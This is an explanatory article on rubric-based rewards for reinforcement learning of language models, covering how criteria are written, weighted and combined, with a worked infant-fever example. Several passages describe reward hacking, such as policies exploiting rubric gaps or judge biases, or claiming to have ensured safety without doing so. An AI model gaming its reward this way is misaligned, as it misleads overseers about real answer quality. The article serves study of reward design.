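# Reward rubrics for language models: how several criteria are combined, and whether combining them changes the optimal policy

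## What a reward rubric is, and what it means for the optimal policy to shift

A reward rubric is a list of criteria for judging a language model's answer, plus a rule that combines the verdicts into one number. Developers use this number as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They use rubrics mainly for requests whose answers a program can't check, such as medical advice, research reports or creative writing. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, but the answer that scores highest on a combination of criteria may not be the one the designers wanted. Whether it is depends on the criteria, the rule that combines them, and which of several meanings of "optimal" one uses.

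### Reinforcement learning on text

A language model writes text in small pieces, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Given a prompt, it therefore assigns some probability to every possible response. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to response probabilities a policy. In each round of training, the model writes some responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

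In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe distinguishes two established sources for the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. This works for almost any request, but it requires many comparisons, it combines every aspect of quality into one preference, and the reward model can learn to reward incidental features such as length or formatting. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response by running test cases on code or comparing a final number with the known answer. A fixed check is much harder to exploit, but it works only when there is a clear answer to check against. Kimi's page about the K2 model gives mathematics and competition coding as typical verifiable tasks, and writing a research report as one that people usually consider non-verifiable.

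The research report is usually scored by a judge instead of a checking program. The judge is a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the report, that reads the response and gives it a score. Judges agree with people fairly well in many settings, but Wolfe lists several known biases. A judge may give higher scores to longer responses, to the response that comes first in its prompt, or to text it wrote itself, and it does badly on questions it could not have answered.

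Most training set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge is the KL penalty. It takes each response the policy writes, computes the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes that response than the reference model did, averages this over responses, and multiplies the average by a strength β. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes it expensive for the policy to wander into strange regions where the judge's scores mean little. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the standard objective for rubric rewards in this form:

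expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the most common algorithm in their table of rubric methods. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Whether a score of 0.6 makes a response more or less likely therefore depends on the other scores in the group. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which affects how much each criterion counts.

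### Criteria plus an aggregation

A rubric replaces the judge's single overall impression with a set of narrower questions. In Shan and Shao's notation, the rubric for a prompt is a set of criteria c₁ to c_K. A judge scores each criterion, and a separate function, the aggregation, turns those scores into the feedback used in training. In the simplest version, each criterion is yes-or-no and has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as its main form. It also uses a second form, in which the judge reads the whole list with labels of importance and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The aggregation then happens inside the judge, so it can't be written down as a formula.

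Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion of weight 1. There is nothing to combine, so if training on it goes wrong, either the check was bad or the training was at fault. With two criteria, a person or a judge has to decide how much a miss on one counts relative to a miss on the other, and that decision can be wrong even when every criterion is sensible and every verdict is correct.

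Rubrics are attractive because a designer can find the line responsible for a bad score and change it without collecting new preference data. Wolfe also expects detailed criteria to make judges more reliable and so harder to exploit. However, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of reward modelling, warns that a rubric that leaves out an important requirement can produce a misleading reward, and that a policy may exploit either the gap or the judge's mistakes, so that rubric scores rise without the answers getting better. "Better" here means better by the original objective, which is whatever the designers wanted from a response before they broke it into criteria. In medicine, that might be a physician's overall judgement of the answer.

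### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

Shan and Shao trace the approach back to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its developers wrote a set of principles in ordinary language, covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and had a model use them to critique and compare responses. The principles were the same for every prompt. In 2024 Mu and colleagues showed with Rule Based Rewards that developers can compose short natural-language rules and use the result directly as a reward, again mainly for safety.

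It makes sense that safety came first. Wolfe explains that developers often revise their safety guidelines, and if those guidelines are recorded only in thousands of human preference labels, each revision means relabelling. A written list only has to be edited. But a list that covers every prompt has to be general, and a criterion like "the answer is accurate and complete" gives a judge little guidance on a question about a particular drug interaction.

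Criteria for individual prompts were first used in evaluation. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores each response against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) then used rubrics of this kind for training. They had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and about 20,000 scientific prompts, using a reference answer for each. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training with one generic list for all prompts did worse because the list missed what particular prompts required. Wolfe is probably right that no single paper deserves the credit for rubrics, since instructions to judges had been growing more detailed for some time.

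Some newer methods revise the criteria, or the judge that applies them, during training. Shan and Shao acknowledge that fixed criteria can become outdated as the policy changes, but they warn that revising them can create a feedback loop between rubric and policy and let the criteria drift. The reward in such a system has no fixed optimum, which makes it hard to assess whether the optimum has moved.

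### What two laboratories document

Two developers of large models have described their use of rubrics in some detail. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the fuller account and describes two uses. In the first, the team generated practice tasks that require a model to use software tools, attached an explicit rubric to each task, and had a judge discard every attempt that did not meet the success criteria. The model was then trained to imitate the remaining attempts. The rubric verdicts were used only to filter these examples and never entered a reinforcement-learning reward.

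In its second role, a rubric serves as a reward. For requests without a checkable answer, K2 compares its own responses in pairs and ranks them against three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective, grounded tone. The prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, or explaining why the response is good. The K2 team added these to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while the original objective gets worse. The company's data team wrote the third kind for specific situations. The K2 team also keeps retraining the model's judging ability on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that accuracy there carries over to the subjective comparisons.

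The developers can mark some rubrics as mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors" when it combines the three kinds. An outsider therefore has no fixed rule for working out the best response. How well a response does also depends partly on the other responses it is ranked against.

The Kimi team notes in an appendix that its rubrics may lead the model to overstate its certainty on questions that call for caution, because the prescriptive rules penalise disclaimers and hedging, and the core rubrics favour direct, single answers. The team does not measure this effect. Still, it is a clear example, from a developer's own report, of criteria that are individually reasonable but together favour something nobody asked for.

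DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used rubrics more extensively. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the team stopped using conventional reward models, which output only a score, in post-training that series. The team still uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it prepared rubric-guided training data and trained a single model jointly to write responses and evaluate them. The team credits this arrangement with very robust scoring and little need for human labels, but the paragraph describing it gives no figures and no rule for combining the criteria. A model that grades its own work is also an obvious candidate for self-preference, one of the biases Wolfe lists.

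The same report describes a further stage that makes it harder to speak of an optimal policy. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single model to imitate them. By *DeepSeek-V4*'s account, the released model therefore learned from the rewards only indirectly, by imitating policies trained on them.

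### An example with four answers

Laboratories' rubrics are too large, and mostly too private, to compute with by hand. The following case is invented, and so are all of its numbers. A parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. At that age a fever can be the first sign of a serious infection, and the baby needs to see a doctor at once. The rubric has four criteria, each either met or not met:

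- C1: the answer tells the parent to seek emergency care now.
- C2: it explains how to take the baby's temperature.
- C3: it gives advice on feeding and fluids.
- C4: it lists warning signs to watch for.

An expert has given each of four answers an overall score between 0 and 1, which represents the original objective. Answer A only says to go to the emergency department. Answer B is a thorough guide to caring for the baby at home. Answer C tells the parent to seek emergency care and explains how to take the baby's temperature. Answer D covers everything, but only tells the parent to seek care at the very end of a very long text.

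| Answer | C1 emergency care | C2 temperature | C3 feeding, fluids | C4 warning signs | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | not met | not met | not met | 0.8 |
| B | not met | met | met | met | 0 |
| C | met | met | not met | not met | 1.0 |
| D | met | met | met | met | 0.5 |

The expert gives B no marks because a parent who follows it stays at home. The expert gives D half marks because a frightened parent may never reach the last paragraph. No criterion in the list measures that, since the verdicts only record whether an instruction is present, not where it appears.

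### Three senses of "optimal"

Even if training could use the expert's scores directly as the reward, three different policies could be called "optimal".

The first is the maximiser, which is the response with the highest attainable reward, or a policy that always gives that response. Here the response is C. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any policy that divides all its probability among them is also a maximiser. Finding a maximiser only requires knowing which response ranks first.

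The second is the KL-regularised optimum, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty. It has an exact form. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to response y, and r(y) for the reward of y. The optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this π* into the objective. For any policy π, expected reward minus the penalty then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*. The optimum therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards reward, more steeply the smaller β is.

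Suppose the reference model gives each of the four answers a probability of one in four, and β is 0.5. The KL-regularised optimum then writes C 46% of the time, A 31%, D 17% and B 6%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the share of C to 88% and reduces B's to almost zero. Changing the reference model has an even larger effect. If it writes B 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, then with β at 0.5 the optimum still writes B 87% of the time, even though B has a reward of zero and the reward is assumed to match the expert's judgement exactly. This is because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs most of the possible gain in reward.

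The third is the policy that training reaches. It depends on which responses the policy happened to write, the judge's mistakes, how the algorithm processes rewards, and when the developers stopped training, none of which appear in the other two definitions. Suppose the reference model that writes B 97% of the time is trained with groups of 16. In about 61% of the first groups, every response is B, so the rewards are equal and give GRPO no differences to learn from. In about 85% of the first groups, C does not appear, so those groups cannot reinforce it even though it is the best answer.

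The textbook penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, whereas *Kimi K2* measures how far it has moved from the previous round's policy. If every round reached its own optimum, the tilts towards higher reward would accumulate, and the policy would approach the one that maximises reward instead of settling at a compromise with the original model.

An optimum shifts when replacing the original objective with the combined reward, and changing nothing else, leads to a different policy. For the KL-regularised optimum, the reference model and β must stay the same, since changing either moves the optimum even if the rubric is unchanged. For the trained policy, a full comparison is rarely possible because it would require a second training run in which an expert scores every response, and rubrics are normally used because no such expert is available.

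In practice, too, a change in reward can shift the optimal policy in one sense but not another. With the even starting point and β at 0.5, a faulty reward might give B 0.9 instead of 0 and leave the other scores unchanged. C is still the maximiser, so a designer who checks only the top answer will find nothing wrong. But the KL-regularised optimal policy now produces B, the answer that keeps a sick baby at home, 29% of the time instead of 6%.

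The maximiser can also change while the KL-regularised optimum barely moves. If the judge scored a fifth response at 1.2, and the reference model would write that response once in a trillion attempts, it would become the new maximiser. The KL-regularised optimum would give it a probability of only about three in a trillion, and a training run that never sampled it would end where it would have ended anyway. Two runs with the same reward, maximiser and KL-regularised optimum can also finish in different places because they sampled different responses early on.

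## Writing the criteria: what makes a rubric good

The fever rubric has no criterion for where the emergency advice appears. Writers leave gaps like this when they list the criteria, before anyone chooses weights. Experiments provide evidence on some of the decisions involved in writing that list.

### General criteria or criteria for one prompt

A general criterion, such as "the answer contains no invented facts", applies to every prompt but misses what a particular prompt requires. This is why Gunjal and colleagues' generic list did worse in training than criteria written for each prompt. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared general and prompt-specific criteria on an internal shopping benchmark at Amazon. A model was trained with different rewards and tested on 200 multi-turn queries. With automatically checkable rewards alone, 38.7% of turns earned a good editorial rating.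 General criteria raised this to 47.8%, and prompt-specific criteria raised it to 65.0%.

Prompt-specific criteria on their own had side effects, including duplicate recommendations and invented item IDs, and adding general criteria removed most of these. The editorial rating evidently did not reflect these faults, since using both kinds gave 63.4%, no apparent gain. For their instruction-following experiments, the team kept both kinds, giving general criteria 30% of the reward and prompt-specific ones 70%.

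### Fine or coarse

A coarse criterion bundles several requirements. If the fever rubric said "tells the parent to seek emergency care and explains why", a judge would have to guess how to score an answer that does only one of the two. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct their rubric-writing model to test one thing per criterion and to split most criteria that contain the word "and". Shan and Shao cite work in which splitting a judgement into yes-or-no items made it more reliable, and other work suggesting that small judge models need precise criteria more than large ones do.

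But splitting a criterion can give a topic more weight than the writer intended. If the writer divides C3 into feeding frequency, amount of fluid and signs of dehydration, advice on feeding can earn three points instead of one. To prevent this, the *Chasing the Tail* instructions forbid punishing one error several times, and *QUBRIC* rules out near-duplicates and criteria that follow logically from one another. Judging an answer in parts also misses some qualities of the whole, such as the order of the advice.

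### Met or not met, or a grade

Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to add up, but they produce ties. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five totals, so any group of 16 sampled answers must contain ties, and GRPO can't train the model to prefer one tied answer to another. Grades on a scale would separate more of them, but judges would then have to agree on what each grade means. According to Shan and Shao, agreement with human consensus is only moderate even when the rubric describes every level, with a Kendall's τ of 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 means that two rankings match. *QUBRIC* and *Chasing the Tail* both use yes-or-no verdicts in training, so their results don't show what grades would have added.

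### Requirements or prohibitions

HealthBench criteria carry between −10 and +10 points (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*), so a criterion can penalise harmful content as well as reward useful content. The *Chasing the Tail* instructions instead require criteria to be worded so that "yes" is always good. A prohibition then becomes something like "avoids an incorrect primary diagnosis".

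Penalising a fault and rewarding its absence usually give the same optimal policy. Suppose one rubric subtracts w points from every response with the fault, and another adds w points to every response without it. For any given prompt, the second reward is then higher by w on every response. This constant doesn't change the ranking of responses, cancels with the normalising constant Z in the KL-regularised optimum, and drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The equivalence fails only if the scorer divides the two rubrics' scores by different totals or sets negative scores to zero.

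If a rubric has no prohibitions, an answer can meet every requirement and still contain dangerous advice. But prohibitions cover only the faults the writer foresaw, and a very short answer avoids nearly all of those. A prohibition can also create a fault, and the Kimi team suspected that its own rules against hedging did this.

### Asking for a mention or for substance

The sentence "watch for any warning signs" meets the criterion "the answer mentions warning signs" but helps nobody. A policy trained on this criterion can learn to add that sentence and raise its score without improving its advice. A more substantive criterion might require the answer to name difficulty breathing, refusal to feed and unusual sleepiness, and to say what the parent should do on noticing them.

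The *Chasing the Tail* instructions warn against rubrics in which every line has the form "the response mentions A". Shan and Shao describe an extreme case in which a policy writes that it has ensured safety but does nothing else about it.

Criteria about substance are harder to judge. Zhang, Feng and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that leave it to the judge. A judge can grade "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by looking for that explanation, but must already know the science to grade "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands". They measured how well four judge models agreed with a fifth, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.72 on criteria that contained the answer and 0.61 on the rest. Agreement was higher on the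 first kind for all four judges, but the size of the gap is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 items left the knowledge to the judge.

Writing the answer into the criterion makes the verdict more reliable, but it brings the criterion closer to checking only for a mention, because a response can contain the words "hydrogen bonding" without explaining anything. Criteria that require a connection between facts are a reasonable compromise.

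### Written by experts, generated by a model, or revised during training

Experts know what matters in their field, but they are expensive to hire. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians. Models write criteria cheaply, but the result depends heavily on what they are given. A model with only the prompt tends to produce the obvious requirements, while one that also has a good and a bad response can look for the differences between them.

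Other developers revise the criteria during training, as the policy changes. OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, and DR Tulu, a system for long research tasks by Shao and colleagues, write rubrics from the policy's current outputs, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Shan and Shao report that the criteria in another such system, EvoLM, changed from "ensure mathematical accuracy" to checks for a specific numerical answer.

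Xu and colleagues report results for OnlineRubrics on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. Training with OnlineRubrics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 33.5% to 55.0%, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. Much of the apparent gain probably came from longer answers. Xu and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own rubric generator and judge, both frozen by then, and reached 56.2%, or 44.8% after adjusting for length. The OnlineRubrics figures come from an earlier paper with its own training set-up, so this is weak evidence against revising rubrics in general, but it shows how a revised rubric can fail.

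### Testing verdicts against experts

Researchers test a finished rubric by comparing verdicts on its criteria with experts' verdicts, by checking whether the response people prefer scores higher, or by training a model on the rubric and measuring the model's performance.

HealthBench offers the largest comparison with experts. Besides the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, it has 34 consensus criteria that apply across many conversations. For these consensus criteria, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements. In each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a response and marked one criterion as met or not met. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case.

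GPT-4.1 then served as the automatic judge, and it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score against the physicians was 0.709, while the scores between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Macro F1 averages accuracy-like scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge gains little by always giving the more common verdict.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied the disagreements and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, the subject of C1 in the fever rubric. The criterion they were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the statistical model. Value-laden wording in a criterion had a detectable but tiny effect.

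Missing information had a clearer effect. The split rate was 28.0% when a consensus of physicians had found the prompt ambiguous or lacking context, compared with 13.2% when they had found no uncertainty. It was only 13.4% when medicine had no settled answer. So a writer who wants consistent verdicts may do better to clarify the prompt than to refine the criterion. But even this distinction accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may come from physicians contradicting themselves, but this can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice.

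This kind of agreement shows only that different readers apply a criterion the same way. Even if every physician agreed that answer D in the fever example meets all four criteria, the rubric would still overrate it.

### Predicting which response people prefer

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues built a large collection of rubrics around the second test. They gave a language model prompts and responses from public datasets, with labels for which response was better, and asked it to write criteria to explain the preference. Some criteria were hard rules, which the user had stated, and others were principles, which covered more general qualities such as sound reasoning. For a request to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative, the hard rule was to produce a negative form, and one principle was to keep the rest of the meaning. The principle separates "I was not delighted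 to hear from you" from "I did not hear from you".

Next, the same language model judged the responses again using the new rubric. The team discarded a training example if the model's verdict on that pair contradicted the label, and discarded the rubric if the model got fewer than half of a prompt's pairs right. The collection covers about 35,700 prompts. The team trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from a prompt alone and another to choose between two responses using the rubric.

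Across eight benchmarks, the pair averaged 70.1% correct choices. The best comparable judge of about the same size reached 61.7%, so the 8.4% improvement the paper reports is in percentage points. The same 8-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% when it was only prompted to write a rubric and judge by it, so the training made a large difference.

Xu and colleagues extended this with Rubric-ARM, which uses reinforcement learning to train the judge and the writer in turn. With the writer frozen, the judge is rewarded for choosing the preferred response. Then, with the judge frozen, the writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. Average accuracy rose to 74.8%. It was 72.4% when the writer was trained before the judge, presumably because the writer learns little from an unreliable judge.

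For the science and medical prompts in *OpenRubrics*, other reward models chose the preferred response. Two of the eight benchmarks pair a response that obeys all the user's constraints with one that breaks some, so they measure compliance more than taste. The consistency filter keeps any rubric that leads to the right choice, even for a bad reason. For example, the criterion "mentions a guideline" passes if only the better of two answers happens to mention one.

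The system that predicted preferences better also produced a better trained model, though the gains varied by test. Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM and the *OpenRubrics* system to label pairs of responses, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each system's labels. Rubric-ARM scored 4.7 points higher than *OpenRubrics* at predicting preferences. The model trained on its labels scored 3.1 points higher on the average of two tests of general answer quality, but only 0.9 and 0.7 points higher on two tests of following instructions.

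### Training a model on the rubric

The most direct test is the most expensive, because each rubric variant needs its own training run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did several such runs with the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, judge, algorithm and training budget.

They argue that the prompt limits the quality of the rubric. No list can cover all the good answers to "explain machine learning", so the criteria come out vague. Simply narrowing the prompt can make matters worse. In one case, a model rewrote a question about safe testosterone levels to ask for the limit in a particular guideline. The criteria then required one figure and its attribution, and all four sampled responses failed all six criteria, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

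*QUBRIC* instead extracts key points from the answers of several strong models and builds a realistic scenario around one or two of them. The testosterone question became a case about a powerlifter's abnormal test result. Ten of the 13 criteria for this case separated the four responses. To write the criteria, a model compares a strong model's response with the policy's and looks for what the policy left out. A filter then keeps only the prompts on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

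The team measured the result on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of responses to difficult prompts. The starting model and the *QUBRIC* variants scored as follows.

| Version | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no rubric training | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
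| Criteria written without the policy's response | 71.1 | 53.9 |
| No filter on difficulty | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training on rubrics for the original prompts made the model slightly worse than no rubric training. On hard prompts, writing the criteria without the policy's response removed nearly all of the gain. This comparison is the most informative one for a writer of criteria because it changes only how the criteria are produced.

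Other tests were less favourable. Performance on IFEval, which uses a program to check strict formatting instructions, fell from 84.0 to 82.3 under the full method. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, the version with only reworded prompts did as well as the full method, so a designer who used only that test would have concluded that the narrowing made no difference.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

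*Chasing the Tail* gives a theoretical reason to write criteria that distinguish between strong answers. It starts from the KL-regularised optimal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β).

Let r* be the true quality of a response, on a scale where the reference model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A response at 0.9 is better than 90% of what the reference model would write. Suppose the rubric score depends only on true quality, r = f(r*), and the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rubric may then misrank responses, but it can't cluster their scores.

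Because the scores always have the same spread, the optimum lies at the same KL distance from the reference model whatever errors the rubric makes. Two rubrics used with the same β therefore differ only in the quality they obtain, which is

expected quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of responses with rubric score u. The factor e^(u/β) grows exponentially with u, so the result depends mostly on responses with high rubric scores. When β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has 0.7%.

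A perfect rubric then gives an expected quality of 0.90. A rubric that reverses the order of the bottom half of answers still gives 0.90 to two decimals. One that reverses the top half gives only 0.60, and as β shrinks this falls towards 0.5, the quality of an average answer from the reference model. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' calculations, a rubric that orders only the best 10% correctly comes close to the ideal result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the reference model.

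The assumptions leave out some familiar problems. Real rubrics produce ties, and they give equally good answers different scores when only one contains the right phrase. The exponential weight also falls on answers that the *rubric* scores highly, which may include terrible ones such as answer B, which meets three of the four fever criteria. Comparing two excellent answers would not reveal that error.

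The practical method follows the theory fairly closely. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt. The current rubric scores a pool of candidate answers, and GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds or revises criteria to tell them apart. The team repeats this for several rounds. One medical prompt describes a girl with a blood clot in a vein behind the eye, and two strong answers tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. (The new criterion asks whether the answer "mentions" imaging, so the method doesn't escape the weakness of mentions.)

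The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics from different stages of this process. In the table below, "ordinary" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "strong" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from 16 leading models. The accuracy column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 when comparing two relatively good responses, with ties counted as wrong. The last two columns describe the trained model in the medical domain.

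| Rubric | Accuracy on good responses | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One ordinary pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One strong pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four strong pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four strong, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rates in finance and on general prompts also rose with stronger and more diverse pairs. In longer training runs, models trained on the first rubric, or on one revised with a single pair, peaked early and then deteriorated quickly. Models trained on a rubric revised with four diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

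GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The team used the same model for both to remove differences in preference between writer and judge, but a policy could then win by suiting GPT-4.1's preferences. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so scores on that benchmark are a useful check, and they broadly support the claim.

### Why there is no accepted definition of a good rubric

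Different tests of the same rubric can give conflicting results. *Chasing the Tail* found that adding one ordinary pair improved the accuracy and the win rate but lowered the HealthBench score. Replacing four strong pairs with four diverse ones lowered the accuracy but produced a better model in every domain. The paper also reports a similar result for a conventional reward model. Adding answers from a stronger model to its training data raised the resulting policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but did not change its HealthBench score.

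Each measure also has a limitation. Agreement with experts does not reveal requirements missing from the list. Preference accuracy depends on the pairs in the test, which may be very different from what the policy writes after a thousand training steps. The quality of the trained model is closest to what designers care about, but it depends on the prompts, the judge and the algorithm as well as the rubric, and someone still has to measure it, often with another rubric or judge. Shan and Shao add that methods differ so much in base models, benchmarks and training procedures that their published results are hard to compare, and that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing them.

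Some teams judge criteria more simply, by how well they separate the policy's current answers. The *Chasing the Tail* instructions suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria. This helps produce a training signal, but it is a poor way to decide what matters. If all 16 sampled answers tell the parent to seek emergency care, C1 doesn't separate them, but deleting it would remove the only incentive for later versions of the policy to keep saying so.

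The natural definition of a good rubric would be one that has the same best answer as the original objective. Checking this requires the expert's scores, which are usually unavailable. This definition also makes quality a property of the whole rubric, including the aggregation, so improving a single criterion can make the rubric worse. Suppose the writer improves C1 by requiring the emergency advice in the opening sentences, and answer D now fails it. With one point per criterion, D falls from four points to three. D was the best answer under the old rubric, but now it ties with B, the worst of the four answers.

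## Combining criteria by a weighted sum

Answer D tied with B because the rubric counted every criterion as one point. Most rubric rewards are a more flexible version of this count, in which each criterion has its own weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on how rubric training goes wrong, writes the usual form as

reward = clip( Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ₊ wᵢ )

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i applies to the response and 0 if not, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and Σ₊ adds up only the positive weights. Criteria for prohibited behaviour have negative weights, so the response loses points when the judge finds that behaviour. Clipping turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1.

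The same formula works when the judge grades each criterion instead of answering yes or no. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a scoring system with grades from 0 to 4. Two criteria with weights 10 and 5 and grades 4 and 2 contribute 50 points out of a possible 60. If negative criteria subtract 30 points, the score out of 100 is 100 × (50 − 30)/60, or 33.3.

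Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the total weight so that rewards are comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. The division doesn't affect which response ranks first for a given prompt, but it does change the KL-regularised optimum, which depends on the reward divided by β. Dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. Without the division, a prompt with 20 criteria would pull the policy further from the reference model than a prompt with 7.

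The upper limit has no effect, because a response that meets every requirement and breaks no prohibition scores exactly 1, but the lower limit can change scores. Suppose the fever rubric also prohibits recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for babies, with a weight of −2 against 1 for each of the other criteria. A version of B that recommends aspirin scores (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, the same as A, which recommends taking the baby to hospital. An answer that only explains how to take a temperature and recommends aspirin scores −0.25, which clipping raises to 0, so further dangerous advice in that answer would not lower its score.

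### Compensation

With equal weights on the original four criteria, the four answers score as follows. The last two columns give the KL-regularised optimum for a uniform reference model and β of 0.5, first with the expert's score as the reward and then with the rubric's.

| Answer | Rubric reward | Expert's score | Share under expert's score | Share under rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, emergency care only | 0.25 | 0.8 | 31% | 10% |
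| B, home-care guide | 0.75 | 0 | 6% | 28% |
| C, emergency care and temperature | 0.50 | 1.0 | 46% | 17% |
| D, everything, with the urgent advice last | 1.00 | 0.5 | 17% | 46% |

D earns the highest reward. If the policy never writes an answer like D, the next highest is B, which misses the emergency. B loses a quarter of the reward for that omission but earns the other three quarters with advice on temperature, feeding and warning signs. Making up for a missed criterion by meeting others is called compensation.

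Compensation also affects the expert's score on average. Moving from the reference model to the KL-regularised optimum raises the expected rubric reward from 0.63 to 0.77 but lowers the expected value of the expert's score from 0.58 to 0.48. So the policy gets worse by the original objective even if the judge makes no mistakes and training works perfectly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why training would tend to find such answers. When clipping has no effect, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the policy meets each criterion. Meeting a criterion therefore adds a fixed amount of reward, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency adds as much as a reminder to drink fluids, but the first takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack, while earlier training has already made the second easy. This argument concerns the objective and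 does not prove what an algorithm will do, though the paper also attributes a decline in answer quality in its medical experiments to the sum.

Designers sometimes want a high score on one criterion to offset a low score on another. If someone asks for three gift ideas, two excellent suggestions can make up for a missing third. Offsetting becomes a problem when one criterion determines whether the others have any value, as C1 does here.

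Changing the weights can correct part of the ranking in the example. If the other criteria keep a weight of 1, C beats B when C1 has a weight above 2. But D meets every criterion that C meets, so no positive weights can put C above D. To reproduce the expert's full order of C, A, D, B, the weights of C2, C3 and C4 must add up to less than zero (so that A beats D), while C2 itself must be positive (so that C beats A). The rubric would then penalise advice on feeding and warning signs because it makes the answer longer. Adding the missing criterion about where the emergency advice appears is a much better solution.

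### Where weights come from

Designers can set the weights themselves, fit them to preference data, derive them from correlations among criteria, or adapt them during training (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*). Equal weights are the usual default. Weights based on correlations can reduce double counting when several criteria measure nearly the same thing.

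Experts can assign points to each criterion, as in HealthBench. This is easy to ask of them, but they have to foresee how the points will add up. A physician who gives 10 points to emergency advice and 4 to each of three minor items may not notice that the minor items together outweigh the emergency advice.

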